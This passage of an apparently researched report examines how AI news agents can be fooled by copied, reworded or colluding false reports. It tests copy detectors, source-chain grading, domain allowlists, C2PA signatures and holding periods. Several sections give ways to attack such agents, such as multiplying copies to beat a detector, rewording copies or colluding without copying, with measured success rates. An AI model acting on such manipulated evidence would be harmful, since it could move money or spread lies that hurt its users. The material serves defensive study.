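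The researchers also looked at why the articles matched. Of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated (one outlet had licensed the piece from another), eight reproduced the same press release, and one was an aggregator's reprint. The other 27 were false matches that shared only standard text such as login pages. Removing such text eliminated nearly all of these errors and left the overall rate at 18.9 percent. An AI assistant drafted the labels. Two of the researchers then labeled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether the two articles had a common source.

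About a third of the pairs were agency copy, so an agent that looked only for "Reuters" or "AP" at the top of a story would miss most of the copying.

AI systems also cite copies as if they were separate sources. Zhao and colleagues audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had passed an automatic check for correctness, yet 33.2 percent cited several web pages that all traced back to one original source. Another 10.5 percent had no valid citation or relied on a single source. The audit covered one service and mainly Chinese text, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

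### Whether models count copies as confirmation

Metales and colleagues tested whether copies persuade language models. They asked four models to judge 80 false claims, such as where someone was born, about invented people, so the models could not check the claims from memory. Each prompt showed one or more one-sentence reports from invented outlets, and the model had to answer true or false. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

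| Model | 1 report | 3 identical copies | 10 identical copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies and a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (small) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (small) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models accepted far more lies after reading three copies of a report than after reading one. A note explaining that the copies were reprints of a single wire story made no significant difference. The models accepted lies less often after ten copies than after three. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but that explains only part of the drop.

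The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62 percent. Putting the names of well-known outlets (Reuters, AP and BBC News) on the identical copies lowered phi4's acceptance from 90 to 55 percent, perhaps because three competitors rarely publish exactly the same sentence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow the note but overreacted. Three reprints of a wire story are worth as much as one report, and the model accepted 64 percent of the false claims when it saw one report without a note. With the note, it accepted none of them and also rejected every true claim about an invented person. If the cash agent worked this way, accurately labeling all the stories about its bank's failure as coming from one agency could make it dismiss a real failure. The model did better when it could answer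 "unsure," and it gave that answer for every claim with the note.

Copies also made phi4 more likely to accept a lie when it had the option to answer "unsure." With one report, it answered "unsure" to 68 percent of the lies and "true" to the rest. With three copies of the report, it answered "true" to 96 percent.

These are older models, and some newer ones do much better when they are told how the reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report was 65 percent reliable, and the prompt stated exactly how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. When the three reports were pure copies,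 it counted them as about 2.9 reports instead of one.

Telling the model to count each source once reduced Haiku's errors when the reports were copies but increased them when the reports had erred separately. The instruction never improved the two stronger models' answers, and it made them worse whenever the reports were not full copies. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, three agreeing reports from one source carry as much evidence as 1.7 independent reports, so counting them as one discards some of that evidence. Developers would need to test such an instruction on the model they plan to use.

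The bigger problem for a news agent is that nobody gives it the correlations. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus and Sol still adjusted for it but matched the exact probability in only 32 and 44 percent of cases, respectively.

### Repetition against reputation

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 open-weight models discount a repeated rumor when a better source contradicts it. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, attributed each version to a different source, and made each model choose between them. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts.

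Lu and Zhang's forecasting models, by contrast, hardly reacted to publishers' names. The difference may be due to the task, because a model choosing between two equally plausible facts has little besides the source to guide it.

Repetition overturned the preference for the government version, and all 13 models favored the social media version when it appeared twice and the government version once. The average shift was 34 percentage points when two accounts had posted the claim and 30 when the same account appeared twice. When two accounts were listed above a single copy of the text, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government version. Repeating the text therefore had much more effect than adding a second account. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiment, where three copies from one outlet had no effect on Llama 3.2, although the model was judging whether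 one claim was true there, not choosing between two.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preference between sources. Further training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect by up to 79.2 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the original preference. The researchers don't know whether this holds for material more realistic than tables of fictional facts.

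A simpler option is to remove the copies before the model reads them, which seems to lose little. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), models received up to five copies of the same document. The extra copies mostly made no significant difference to whether the answers were correct, and the few significant changes were under 4 percentage points in either direction.

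### Counting chains instead of articles

Metales and colleagues compared several ways of using the copy detector. They simulated 30 days of news for a system that learns from the claims it accepts. Each run had 500 true claims and 171 lies. Half the true claims had one source, 30 percent had two and 20 percent had three. The lies spread as one false report with ten copies, as one with ten reworded copies, or through two colluding outlets that told the same lie without copying each other. The table shows the share of claims that each rule accepted.

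| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Colluding lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two chains | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4 judges all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4 judges one report per chain | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |

Requiring three reports was the worst rule for copied news, because it accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true stories. It blocked lies from colluding outlets only because the simulation had just two such outlets. With a third, the rule would have accepted those lies too.

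Requiring two chains should in principle stop copied lies, since a report and its copies form one chain. But the detector has to catch every copy. It catches each with probability 0.92, so if its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43. The chance that at least one gets through and looks like a second source is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

This matches the 57 percent in the table. With 20 copies instead of ten, the figure would be 81 percent. To keep the figure below 5 percent with ten copies, the detector would have to catch about 99.5 percent of them. A forger can therefore beat a fairly good detector by making more copies.

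The rule accepted 50 percent of true claims because the researchers assumed that half of them had one source. When they raised that share to 80 percent, the rule accepted only 22 percent of true claims. Breaking news may well be closer to the 80 percent case.

The detector worked better as a filter. In the last rule, it picks the earliest report from each chain, and a language model judges the claim from those reports alone. A copy the detector misses does less damage this way, because it gives the model a second report to weigh but doesn't automatically trigger acceptance. Across the four models, filtering lowered the acceptance rate for copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and for true claims by at most 4.2 points on average.

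Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least, since it usually accepted a single report anyway. Filtering removed few true claims, but Llama 3.2 had accepted only 28 percent of true claims before filtering, so there were few to remove.

### Recognizing a reworded copy

The word-based detector does not work once a language model has reworded the copies, so Metales and colleagues tried measuring how much new information a second report adds. A reporter who covers an event separately usually finds another witness, figure or quotation, whereas a reworded copy mostly repeats the original's names and numbers. The test lists the names, places, dates, amounts and quotations in the later report and calculates the share that do not appear in the earlier one. If the share is below 0.4, the test treats the later report as a copy. For example, if a second article about the bank's failure contains ten such items and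 eight of them also appear in the first, it scores 0.2 and counts as a copy.

The test scored a randomly chosen machine rewrite lower than a randomly chosen independent report 98 to 99 percent of the time. The comparison used rewrites by three models and 100 pairs of articles that two researchers had separately labeled as independent reports of the same event. At the fixed threshold of 0.4, the test caught 81 to 91 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent pairs. It caught only 74 percent when the rewriting model also invented details. A standard comparison of word frequencies separated the plain rewrites from independent reports about as well, so looking for new names has less of an advantage than it first appears.

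The test recognized only 17 percent of 63 pairs of ordinary news articles that came from the same source, such as one agency story or one interview retold. Journalists who rework a press release usually add some names and figures, perhaps about the local branch or last year's earnings, which make the article look new even though the central claim comes from the same source. Word overlap did better on these pairs because some of the articles kept long passages of the original, but it doesn't catch machine rewrites. None of the measures the researchers tried handled both journalists' and machine rewrites well.

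They then ran the two detectors together on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. The judge saw one report per chain. The share of lies it accepted fell sharply:

| Judge | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Reworded with invented details | Loss of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 57% to 9% | 67% to 14% | 67% to 34% | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 56% to 7% | 62% to 9% | 62% to 25% | 10 points |

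The results for copied lies are inflated because the researchers had found those chains of copies with the same detector they were testing. The results for reworded lies don't have this problem, and they beat the simulation partly because the detector's misses were not independent. Across 20 sets of ten rewrites, the detector missed 6 percent. If those misses had been independent, at least one rewrite would have gotten through in 46 percent of the sets. This happened in only 15 percent, because a few articles accounted for most of the misses. The earlier formula can therefore overstate the risk. However, all of the rewrites came from one model, and a forger could try several articles to find one that evades the detector.

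Llama 3.2 lost 10 points of true claims because repetition had persuaded it of those too.

The filter could also hide corrections from an agent. The test counts names and numbers, not what a report says about them, so it can't distinguish "the regulator confirmed the closure" from "the regulator denied the closure." A short denial that repeats the details of a false story could look like a copy of it. The filter would then drop the denial and show the agent the false story, because it keeps only the earliest report in each chain. The experiment included no denials, and the judge read only the sentence with the claim, so nobody knows how often this would happen. An agent that waits for denials should probably search for them separately, before any filter removes copies.

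### Grading where the evidence came from

A model can also read the cited articles and work out where each got its information. Zhao and colleagues do this as one of six checks on a search agent's answer. For each source cited for the main claim, the grading model names the evidence root, meaning where the information originated, then groups sources with the same root. Reposts, paraphrases and several channels of one organization share a root. Clues to a shared root include identical quotations or a phrase such as "according to AP." Two reporters who covered the same event in person count as separate roots. An article that only says several outlets have reported something adds no root.

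The researchers trained small models to do this grading and tested them on 1,160 search records. The best model got the overall result exactly right 83.9 percent of the time. On the independence check, it scored about 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. An agent could run a model this small on every answer. However, the researchers had rewritten the test answers and added documents where a test case needed them, so real articles whose origins are hidden may be harder to grade.

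They also used the grader to train a search agent to write better-supported answers. The share of answers in the top three of seven grades rose from 19.1 to 40.2 percent, as graded by a separate model. But the number that failed because all their sources shared one root also rose, from 123 to 172 of 512. Far fewer answers failed the earlier checks for having no citation or only one source, so more reached the independence check. The agent could not search again, so if the documents it had all shared one root, training could not help it find a second.

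Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, proposes grading everyone who passed the information along. The idea comes from Islamic scholarship on hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad, in which each report carries the names of the people who transmitted it. Raja applies four of the scholars' rules to AI systems:

- A claim must carry its complete chain of transmission, and a missing link limits it to a weak grade.
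- A chain is generally only as good as its least reliable transmitter.
- A separate chain can raise the grade, but only up to a limit and only if at least one chain is reasonably good.
- Chains that pass through the same person are not separate, however many there are.

Under these rules, the CNBC and Reuters reports of the 2025 tariff rumor would have counted as one chain with a gap at its start. The claim would have received a weak grade, so an agent following the rules would have held it and looked for better evidence. But most news articles don't disclose a complete chain, so a strict agent would also hold back a lot of true news.

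Raja's test suggests how severe that drawback could be. It used 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, some of them deliberately corrupted. The system released none of the corrupted claims, but only 4.8 percent of all claims, mainly because its content checker could not verify most of them. It also never graded the least reliable transmitter, which corrupted 18 percent of what it handled, because too few of that transmitter's claims came up for checking. An AI agent reading news would face the same difficulty with a website it has never seen.

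### When liars do not copy

These methods all look for signs that one report came from another. Colluding outlets can agree on a lie but write their stories separately, which leaves no copying to detect. The two-chain rule accepted every colluding lie in the simulation and 99 percent with real articles. With the same articles, phi4 accepted 62 percent when it saw all reports and 61 percent when it saw one per chain. The detectors merged only 1 percent of the colluding reports, about the same share as for honest, independent reports.

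Letting the detector merge reports more readily would catch more collusion but also block more true news. When it was set to wrongly merge 30 percent of independent reports instead of 5 percent, the share of lies from colluding sources that phi4 accepted fell from 58 to 48 percent, and the share of truths it accepted fell from 49 to 42 percent.

Grading evidence roots is unlikely to solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues' rules count separate first-hand reports as independent, and two invented interviews with two invented witnesses would look like separate first-hand reports. Raja's framework does not cover collusion among transmitters, and Raja notes that related sources would still pass its independence check if they shared no transmitter, type of AI model or original source. Collusion gives the outlets' reports a common cause, which limits how much they can prove, however many agree.

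Metales and colleagues suggest several signals beyond the text's wording, including agency credits, datelines, outlet ownership, publication time, and shared errors or quotations. They did not test any of these signals against collusion. Credits and datelines would help mainly with honest copying, since forgers have no reason to reveal a common origin. Ownership records could expose one person running several sites, unless that person registered them under different names. Timing is ambiguous. It would be suspicious if several unknown sites published the same story within minutes, but many outlets also publish at once when real news breaks.

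Shared errors look like a more promising sign of copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used them to help discount copied book listings, though in their simulations a few carefully colluding sources still got false claims accepted.

Metales and colleagues included an artificial judge in the simulation that did keep collusion down. It was right about 90 percent of claims regardless of how many outlets reported them, and it accepted only 12 percent of the lies in all three attacks. No language model in the experiment came close to that on claims about invented people, but a treasurer might by phoning the deposit insurer.

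## Deployed systems: approved source lists and signed content

Colluding outlets can defeat a rule that counts sources, so a builder may prefer to check who published each report. An allowlist checks the publisher's web address and takes minutes to set up. C2PA checks a cryptographic signature, but it is less useful so far because publishers have used it mainly for pictures and video, while agents following the news mostly read text.

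### Domain restrictions and licensed feeds

The main AI developers differ in how long an allowlist can be. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains, Google accepts 20 in one of its tools for building agents, and xAI accepts five. The treasurer's list (the deposit insurer, the central bank, two news agencies and the bank's own website) would reach xAI's limit. Anthropic's *Server tools* gives no maximum. A builder can either allow or block domains in a request, but not both. Google's *Grounding API*, which connects the company's Gemini models to its search engine, shows only a setting for excluding domains. Excluding domains is a much weaker defense than an allowlist, because a forger can register a domain that isn't on the list yet.

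Approving a domain in OpenAI's or Anthropic's tool also approves its subdomains. Anthropic's search tool can also restrict results to one part of a site. A builder could use this to approve a newspaper's business section but not the pages where it carries press releases, if the two have separate addresses. However, Anthropic's tool for opening full pages checks only the domain, so an entry that names part of a site never matches. An agent with that entry in both tools could find an article but not open it.

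A restriction to approved sources has to cover every search the agent makes. OpenAI offers domain filters in its Responses API but not in its Chat Completions API. Its Agents API applies no filter unless the builder sets one.

Source filters may also fail. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, or 6 percent. This is a single report, and it concerns blocked domains, not allowed ones. Builders can check for the same problem because OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted. If the list includes an unapproved address, the safest response is to discard the whole answer, since the model may have used that page.

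A company can also buy a licensed news feed, which delivers a publisher's stories directly to the company's software. No search engine is involved, so a forger can't get into the feed by setting up a website. The hackers who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account, for example, never got their message onto the AP's wire. But a feed passes on the publisher's own mistakes, such as Bloomberg's headlines about Vinci.

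### Addresses and labels

Lu and Zhang's experiment with forged publisher names showed why an allowlist should check the address the search tool used, not a label in the text. The address is hard to fake because a site opened over an encrypted connection must present a certificate for its domain, and only someone who controls the domain should be able to get one.

Checking a page's address against an approved list doesn't stop an agent from reading a false story on an approved site, whether a hacker or the outlet itself put it there. The outlet may soon correct the story, but the agent may not see the correction immediately. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for example, stores copies of pages and may return an outdated copy.

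Look-alike domains are mainly a danger to people. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* explains that two different addresses can appear identical on screen because letters from different alphabets can look alike. Software that compares every character can tell them apart, but the person who pastes addresses into the allowlist might not. Software can also be fooled. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of security flaws, versions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code before 1.0.111 checked addresses so loosely that an attacker could have registered a domain that passed as trusted.

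Paid press releases are also hard to exclude because a domain filter can't separate them from an approved outlet's own reporting unless the two have separate addresses.

A builder can have the agent run two searches so that it doesn't miss true news that a small local outlet reports first. An unrestricted search could alert the treasurer, but the agent could move money only after a report from an approved source. The treasurer would still get an early warning from a true story in the local newspaper, and a false story on an unknown site would waste the treasurer's time but wouldn't cause the agent to move money.

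### How C2PA signs a photograph

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group that writes the standard. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the coalition's steering committee includes the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the coalition has over 400 other members. The standard's signed records are also called Content Credentials.

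Suppose a news agency's photographer takes a picture of a notice on the door of the company's bank. The notice announces that the regulator has closed the bank. If the camera supports C2PA, it signs the photograph in several steps:

1. The camera writes **assertions**, which are statements about the file, such as when and how the camera created it.
2. It calculates a **hash** of the image, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Suppose this one begins with 7c41. The camera stores it in one of the assertions.
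3. It combines the assertions into a **claim** and signs the claim with a secret key. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, uses the term manifest for the assertions, the claim and the signature together.
4. It attaches a **certificate**, in which an outside authority vouches for the owner of the key.

Software that checks the photograph later can compare the certificate with the **trust list**, C2PA's list of certificates from known and approved sources.

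This signature identifies the camera or program that made the file, not the publisher. IPTC explains that only tools can sign manifests under the current rules, so the publisher adds a second signature with its own certificate. Software can check that certificate against IPTC's list of verified news publishers. IPTC confirms that the organizations on the list publish news but doesn't judge the quality or truth of what they publish.

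IPTC also recommends that publishers delete all earlier records before signing, because details such as the exact time and place of a photograph could endanger a source. The agency would then sign a new record with only the details it is willing to vouch for. This protects the photographer, but the cash agent may never see the camera's original record and may have to trust the agency's account of how the picture was made.

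### One photograph, intact and altered

When the photograph reaches the cash agent, a program called a verifier calculates the hash again. The result begins with 7c41, as it should. The verifier then checks both signatures and looks up both certificates. It reports that the file hasn't changed since the agency signed it, and shows the edits that the agency chose to record.

Suppose a forger takes a genuine photograph of a different bank's closure notice and changes the name to that of the company's bank. The altered file's hash begins with e09b, which doesn't match the record. The forger can't write the new hash into the record without invalidating the signature, and a new signature in the agency's name requires the agency's key. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered file matches is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

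But the forger can delete the record, or sign the altered picture again with different software. The new signature may be valid, since it only has to come from an approved tool. OpenAI and Google attach valid credentials to the images their AI models generate, with a statement that AI made them. An agent that accepted any valid signature would accept those images too, so an agent has to check who signed the file and what the record contains.

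| Photograph | What the verifier reports | What the cash agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's original | Unchanged, signed by the agency | The agency published this picture |
| Name altered, record kept | The file does not match its record | Someone changed the picture after signing |
| Name altered, record deleted | No credentials | Nothing |
| AI-generated, signed by the AI tool | Valid, made with AI | The picture is no evidence of a closure |
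| Genuine picture of a fake notice | Unchanged, signed by the agency | The agency published it, but the bank may be open |

A mismatch doesn't prove bad intent, because a newspaper's website also changes the hash if it shrinks the picture to fit a phone. IPTC therefore tells publishers to sign every version of an image they put online.

The most important limit is in the last row of the table. A signed record of a file's origin and editing history doesn't prove that the file shows something true, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer.

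### What a missing signature means

As long as most content is unsigned, a missing signature is only weak evidence of forgery. Let *s* be the share of a publisher's genuine items that reach the agent with a valid signature, and assume that forgers cannot sign in the publisher's name. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that an item is genuine by 1 − *s*.

If *s* is 2 percent, a missing signature multiplies the odds that the item is genuine by 0.98, which barely changes them. If *s* is 99 percent, it multiplies them by 0.01, and the item is probably a forgery unless there was already strong reason to think it genuine. (Both percentages are invented.) An agent should therefore treat a missing signature as a warning only if the publisher is known to sign everything and the file came through a channel that keeps the record. If a platform deletes the record, *s* is zero for every file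 on that platform, even if the publisher signs everything.

IPTC and C2PA differ on how to treat unsigned media. IPTC hopes that missing credentials will one day be reason enough to suspect a file. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned media, and it warns against assuming anything from missing credentials alone.

### Who signs in 2026

IPTC's July 2026 list of examples of C2PA in public use includes only one news publisher, France Télévisions, which signs the videos of its daily news broadcasts. An undated IPTC page names eight publishers that IPTC has verified, including the BBC, Deutsche Welle and the news agency Agence France-Presse. These publishers can identify themselves with a certificate, but they don't necessarily sign all their work.

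Signing is more common among devices. Canon and Sony sell cameras that support it, and Leica and Nikon sell cameras that support older versions of the standard. Google has added it to its Pixel phones, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs pictures that users have edited with AI.

Social media platforms often use the records without passing them on. LinkedIn shows an icon on signed pictures that users can click for details, but the displayed copy no longer contains the record. Nobody can therefore verify that copy independently. TikTok reads the records of uploaded files to label AI-generated material. Publishers can guard against deletion by storing the record in a database and either adding an invisible watermark to the picture or storing a fingerprint of it. A verifier can then look up the record even from a screenshot, but IPTC warns that both methods sometimes miss a match or find a false one.

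### Text and web articles

All five market hoaxes described earlier spread as text, so signed photographs would not have stopped any of them. C2PA now covers text too. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a page for a software library, describes three methods in version 2.4 of the standard. A publisher can put the record in a web page's code, in a block of characters inside a structured document, or in invisible characters within plain text. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting.

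Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object to C2PA's use of invisible characters to store data. They wrote for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. The invisible characters are meant to select between different forms of a visible character, and using them to store data breaks Unicode's rules. Constable and Hadley concede that this is unlikely to interfere with search or display. They suspect that the European Union's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, helped create pressure for such a method.

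A method for signing text doesn't help an agent until publishers use it, and none of IPTC's examples involves a news publisher that signs its articles. A valid signature on an article's picture is not a reason to trust the article, since a forger could illustrate a false story about a bank with a genuine agency photograph of one of its branches. C2PA offers some protection by letting a signer add a time-stamp that proves a file existed at a certain time. An agent could then notice that a photograph of a line outside the bank dates from last year.

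Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any signature checks in their search tools. Anthropic's search results have no field for signature status, and its tool for opening pages handles only text and PDF files, so it can't open a signed photograph. OpenAI's tool can return the addresses of images, but a builder who wants to verify an image before the agent acts has to add that step, preferably using the original file from the publisher's website.

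### A camera that signed the wrong picture

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. In September, a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a validly signed file from a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so verifiers should no longer trust them.

The cryptography worked as designed, but the camera signed a picture without establishing where it came from. In a white paper from the following month, C2PA (2025) notes that its specifications set requirements for signing tools but do not define how companies implement them. C2PA now has a conformance program that vets products before they can join the trust list.

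Revocation stopped the misuse, but honest photographers lost their certificates too. It also protects only people and agents whose verifiers check for revoked certificates. A full repair requires a corrected camera program and new certificates. IPTC still listed Nikon as a maker of C2PA cameras in July 2026, but its summary doesn't cover the revocation or whether the signing service had resumed.

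### The case for signing, and against relying on it

Supporters present signatures as a complement to fact-checking. EBU (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union, argues for both better tools for journalists who check suspicious material and signatures that guarantee the origin of material from trusted sources. Signatures have an advantage for software because they give a definite answer about a file's origin, whereas programs that look for signs of manipulation can only estimate whether a file was altered. IPTC adds that the signed record can travel with a file to other websites, where a reader could trace the file back to its publisher.

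The main objection is that the publishers who most need to prove who they are may be the last to sign. IPTC says a publisher's certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the cost of signing to come from integrating it into the newsroom's workflow. C2PA replies that organizations of any size can use its standard without paying royalties, but a large broadcaster can still spare the staff more easily than a local newspaper. If agents began to reject unsigned news, they would often reject a local newspaper's true report of a bank failure and wait for a larger outlet to copy it.

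When an article is on the publisher's own website, a signature adds little to checking the address unless someone has hacked the site. It could help then, provided the hacker can't also use the publisher's signing key. Signatures would be most valuable for copies on social media and other websites, where the address doesn't identify the original publisher, but those copies are also the most likely to have lost the record.

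## Theory and rumor data: how long to wait

A holding period can protect an agent even from a false story that an approved publisher has signed, because someone may correct the story before the wait ends. The best delay depends on how quickly people discover that a story is false and how quickly the opportunity to act disappears.

### A model of the wait

Suppose an agent reads a report that is false with probability *q*. Acting on a false report loses *L*. Acting on a true one gains *V* at first, but the gain shrinks at a rate *δ*, so after a delay *t* it is *V*·e^(−*δt*). False stories come to light at a rate *μ*, which means that a false story is still unexposed after *t* with probability e^(−*μt*). If the agent learns in time that the story is false, it does nothing and loses nothing. The expected payoff from acting after a delay *t* is then

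(1 − *q*)*V*·e^(−*δt*) − *qL*·e^(−*μt*)

The agent should keep waiting as long as another minute reduces the expected loss by more than it reduces the expected gain. When *μ* is larger than *δ*, the two balance at

*t* = ln[*qLμ* / ((1 − *q*)*Vδ*)] / (*μ* − *δ*)

If this number is negative, the best delay is zero. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived the same kind of rule for companies deciding whether to make an investment they can't reverse. A company should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

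Suppose the story is 10 percent likely to be false and *L* is ten times *V*. Half of the remaining false stories are exposed every 20 minutes, and the value of acting halves every four hours.

| Delay | Expected gain | Expected loss | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90*V* | 1.00*V* | −0.10*V* |
| 20 minutes | 0.85*V* | 0.50*V* | 0.35*V* |
| 1 hour | 0.76*V* | 0.13*V* | 0.63*V* |
| 81 minutes | 0.71*V* | 0.06*V* | 0.65*V* |
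| 2 hours | 0.64*V* | 0.02*V* | 0.62*V* |
| 4 hours | 0.45*V* | Under 0.01*V* | 0.45*V* |

Acting at once loses money on average, but the best delay, about 81 minutes, raises the payoff to about 0.65*V*. If nobody has debunked the story by then, the probability that it is false has fallen from 10 percent to about 0.7 percent. Any delay between one and two hours does almost as well.

The costs matter more. With the treasurer's earlier costs ($50,000 for a needless transfer and $2 million for a missed bank failure) and the same two half-lives, the agent should move the cash at once if the story is 10 percent likely to be false, and wait about 31 minutes if it is 90 percent likely to be false.

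### When the opportunity disappears first

If the value of acting halves every 20 seconds, as it might for a trader racing other traders, no delay makes acting worthwhile. After 20 seconds the expected gain has halved but nearly all false stories are still unexposed, so the payoff has dropped from −0.1*V* to about −0.54*V*. Whenever the opportunity fades faster than false stories are exposed, the agent should either act at once or not at all, and here acting at once loses money.

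A smaller stake can help, but only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. A trader who buys half as many shares roughly halves both, so a bad bet is still bad, although it loses less. The treasurer can do better by moving just enough cash to cover Friday's payroll. If that secured 60 percent of the gain while risking 20 percent of the loss, acting at once would have a payoff of 0.34*V* instead of −0.1*V*. Bernanke extends the rule to commitments that can be divided this way. The investor commits more until, for the last dollar, the gain from waiting equals the cost of waiting.

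### How long rumors last

A half-life of 20 minutes is plausible for the market hoaxes described earlier, most of which drew a denial within minutes. Other rumors last much longer. Zubiaga and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, studied 330 Twitter conversations about rumors during nine news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. Journalists labeled each rumor true, false or unverified and, where they could, identified the tweet that settled it. True rumors took a median of about two hours to settle, and false ones took more than 14 hours. The journalists left 103 of the 330 unverified. They also found no tweet that settled about 43 percent of the rumors that proved true or false, so the typical times may be longer.

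In the example, if false stories have a half-life of 14 hours and the value of acting still halves every four hours, waiting for a denial never makes acting worthwhile. If the value halved only once a week, the best delay would be about 57 hours.

Professional fact-checks are often slower still. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Hoaxy*, compared when Twitter users shared links to 71 fake-news sites and to six fact-checking sites, and found that the fact-checking links lagged by about 13 hours. That figure is based on total traffic, so it doesn't measure the delay between a false story and its correction. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 rumors about the 2022 US elections. Fact-checkers addressed only 63 of them, and the median first fact-check came four days after the rumor.

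Community Notes, a program on X, is quicker but still takes hours. Users write corrections, and X shows a correction to everyone once raters who normally disagree find it helpful. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours until the first note, and about as long again until the raters reach a verdict. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 percent of the health notes it examined never collected enough votes for a verdict, so an agent learns very little from the absence of a note.

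X has let AI programs write notes since September 2025, but they also start late because they receive a post only after users have signaled doubt about it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the median post was between three and ten hours old when it reached them, depending on how much doubt the feed required. In the fastest feed, a tenth of the posts arrived within nine minutes.

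Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, used a language model to search 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts for comments that disputed the post with reasons or evidence. The median post received its first such comment after six minutes and its first community note after 9.7 hours. An agent could treat these comments as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof, because the researchers counted attempted corrections whether or not they were right, and posts without a displayed note drew some too. Posts about finance drew fewer of these comments than other posts.

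The model also assumes that every false story comes to light eventually. Waiting is useful only while it is likely to bring new information, so if 30 percent of false stories never come to light, the best delay in the original example falls to about 70 minutes and the payoff to 0.37*V*. If three-quarters never do, no delay makes acting worthwhile.

### What silence means

In the model, an hour without a denial makes a story more likely to be true. But true rumors on Twitter were settled much faster than false ones, which suggests that an hour with neither a confirmation nor a denial makes a story less likely to be true. Suppose confirmations of true stories have a half-life of two hours and denials of false ones have a half-life of 14 hours. If a story starts out 90 percent likely to be true, the probability falls to 53 percent after seven hours without either.

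*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) analyzes this problem for someone who must take an irreversible action and can first look for conclusive evidence on either side. A person who looks only for a denial and finds none becomes more confident in the story, while one who looks only for confirmation and finds none becomes less confident. If the person divides the search equally and finds nothing, their confidence doesn't change.

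The best strategy depends on how sure the person is at the start. Someone who is nearly certain should act at once. A fairly confident person should look for contrary evidence and act if none appears within a limited time, much like an agent with a holding period. A very unsure person should keep looking until proof arrives, if searching takes little effort.

An agent can therefore wait for a confirmation instead of waiting to see whether a denial appears. With the two-hour half-life for confirmations and a value that halves every four hours, waiting for a confirmation has an expected payoff of 0.6*V*, while waiting to see whether a denial appears makes acting worthless. The calculation assumes that every true story eventually gets a confirmation and that nobody can forge one. The second assumption is hard to satisfy on the open web, but a call to the deposit insurer comes close to satisfying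 it.

### Who can deny the story

False reports are exposed quickly when one person or office knows the answer and the public believes them. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, false reports claimed that floodwater had entered the New York Stock Exchange. People in the building could see whether it had flooded, and Shao and colleagues note that a correction came in less than an hour.

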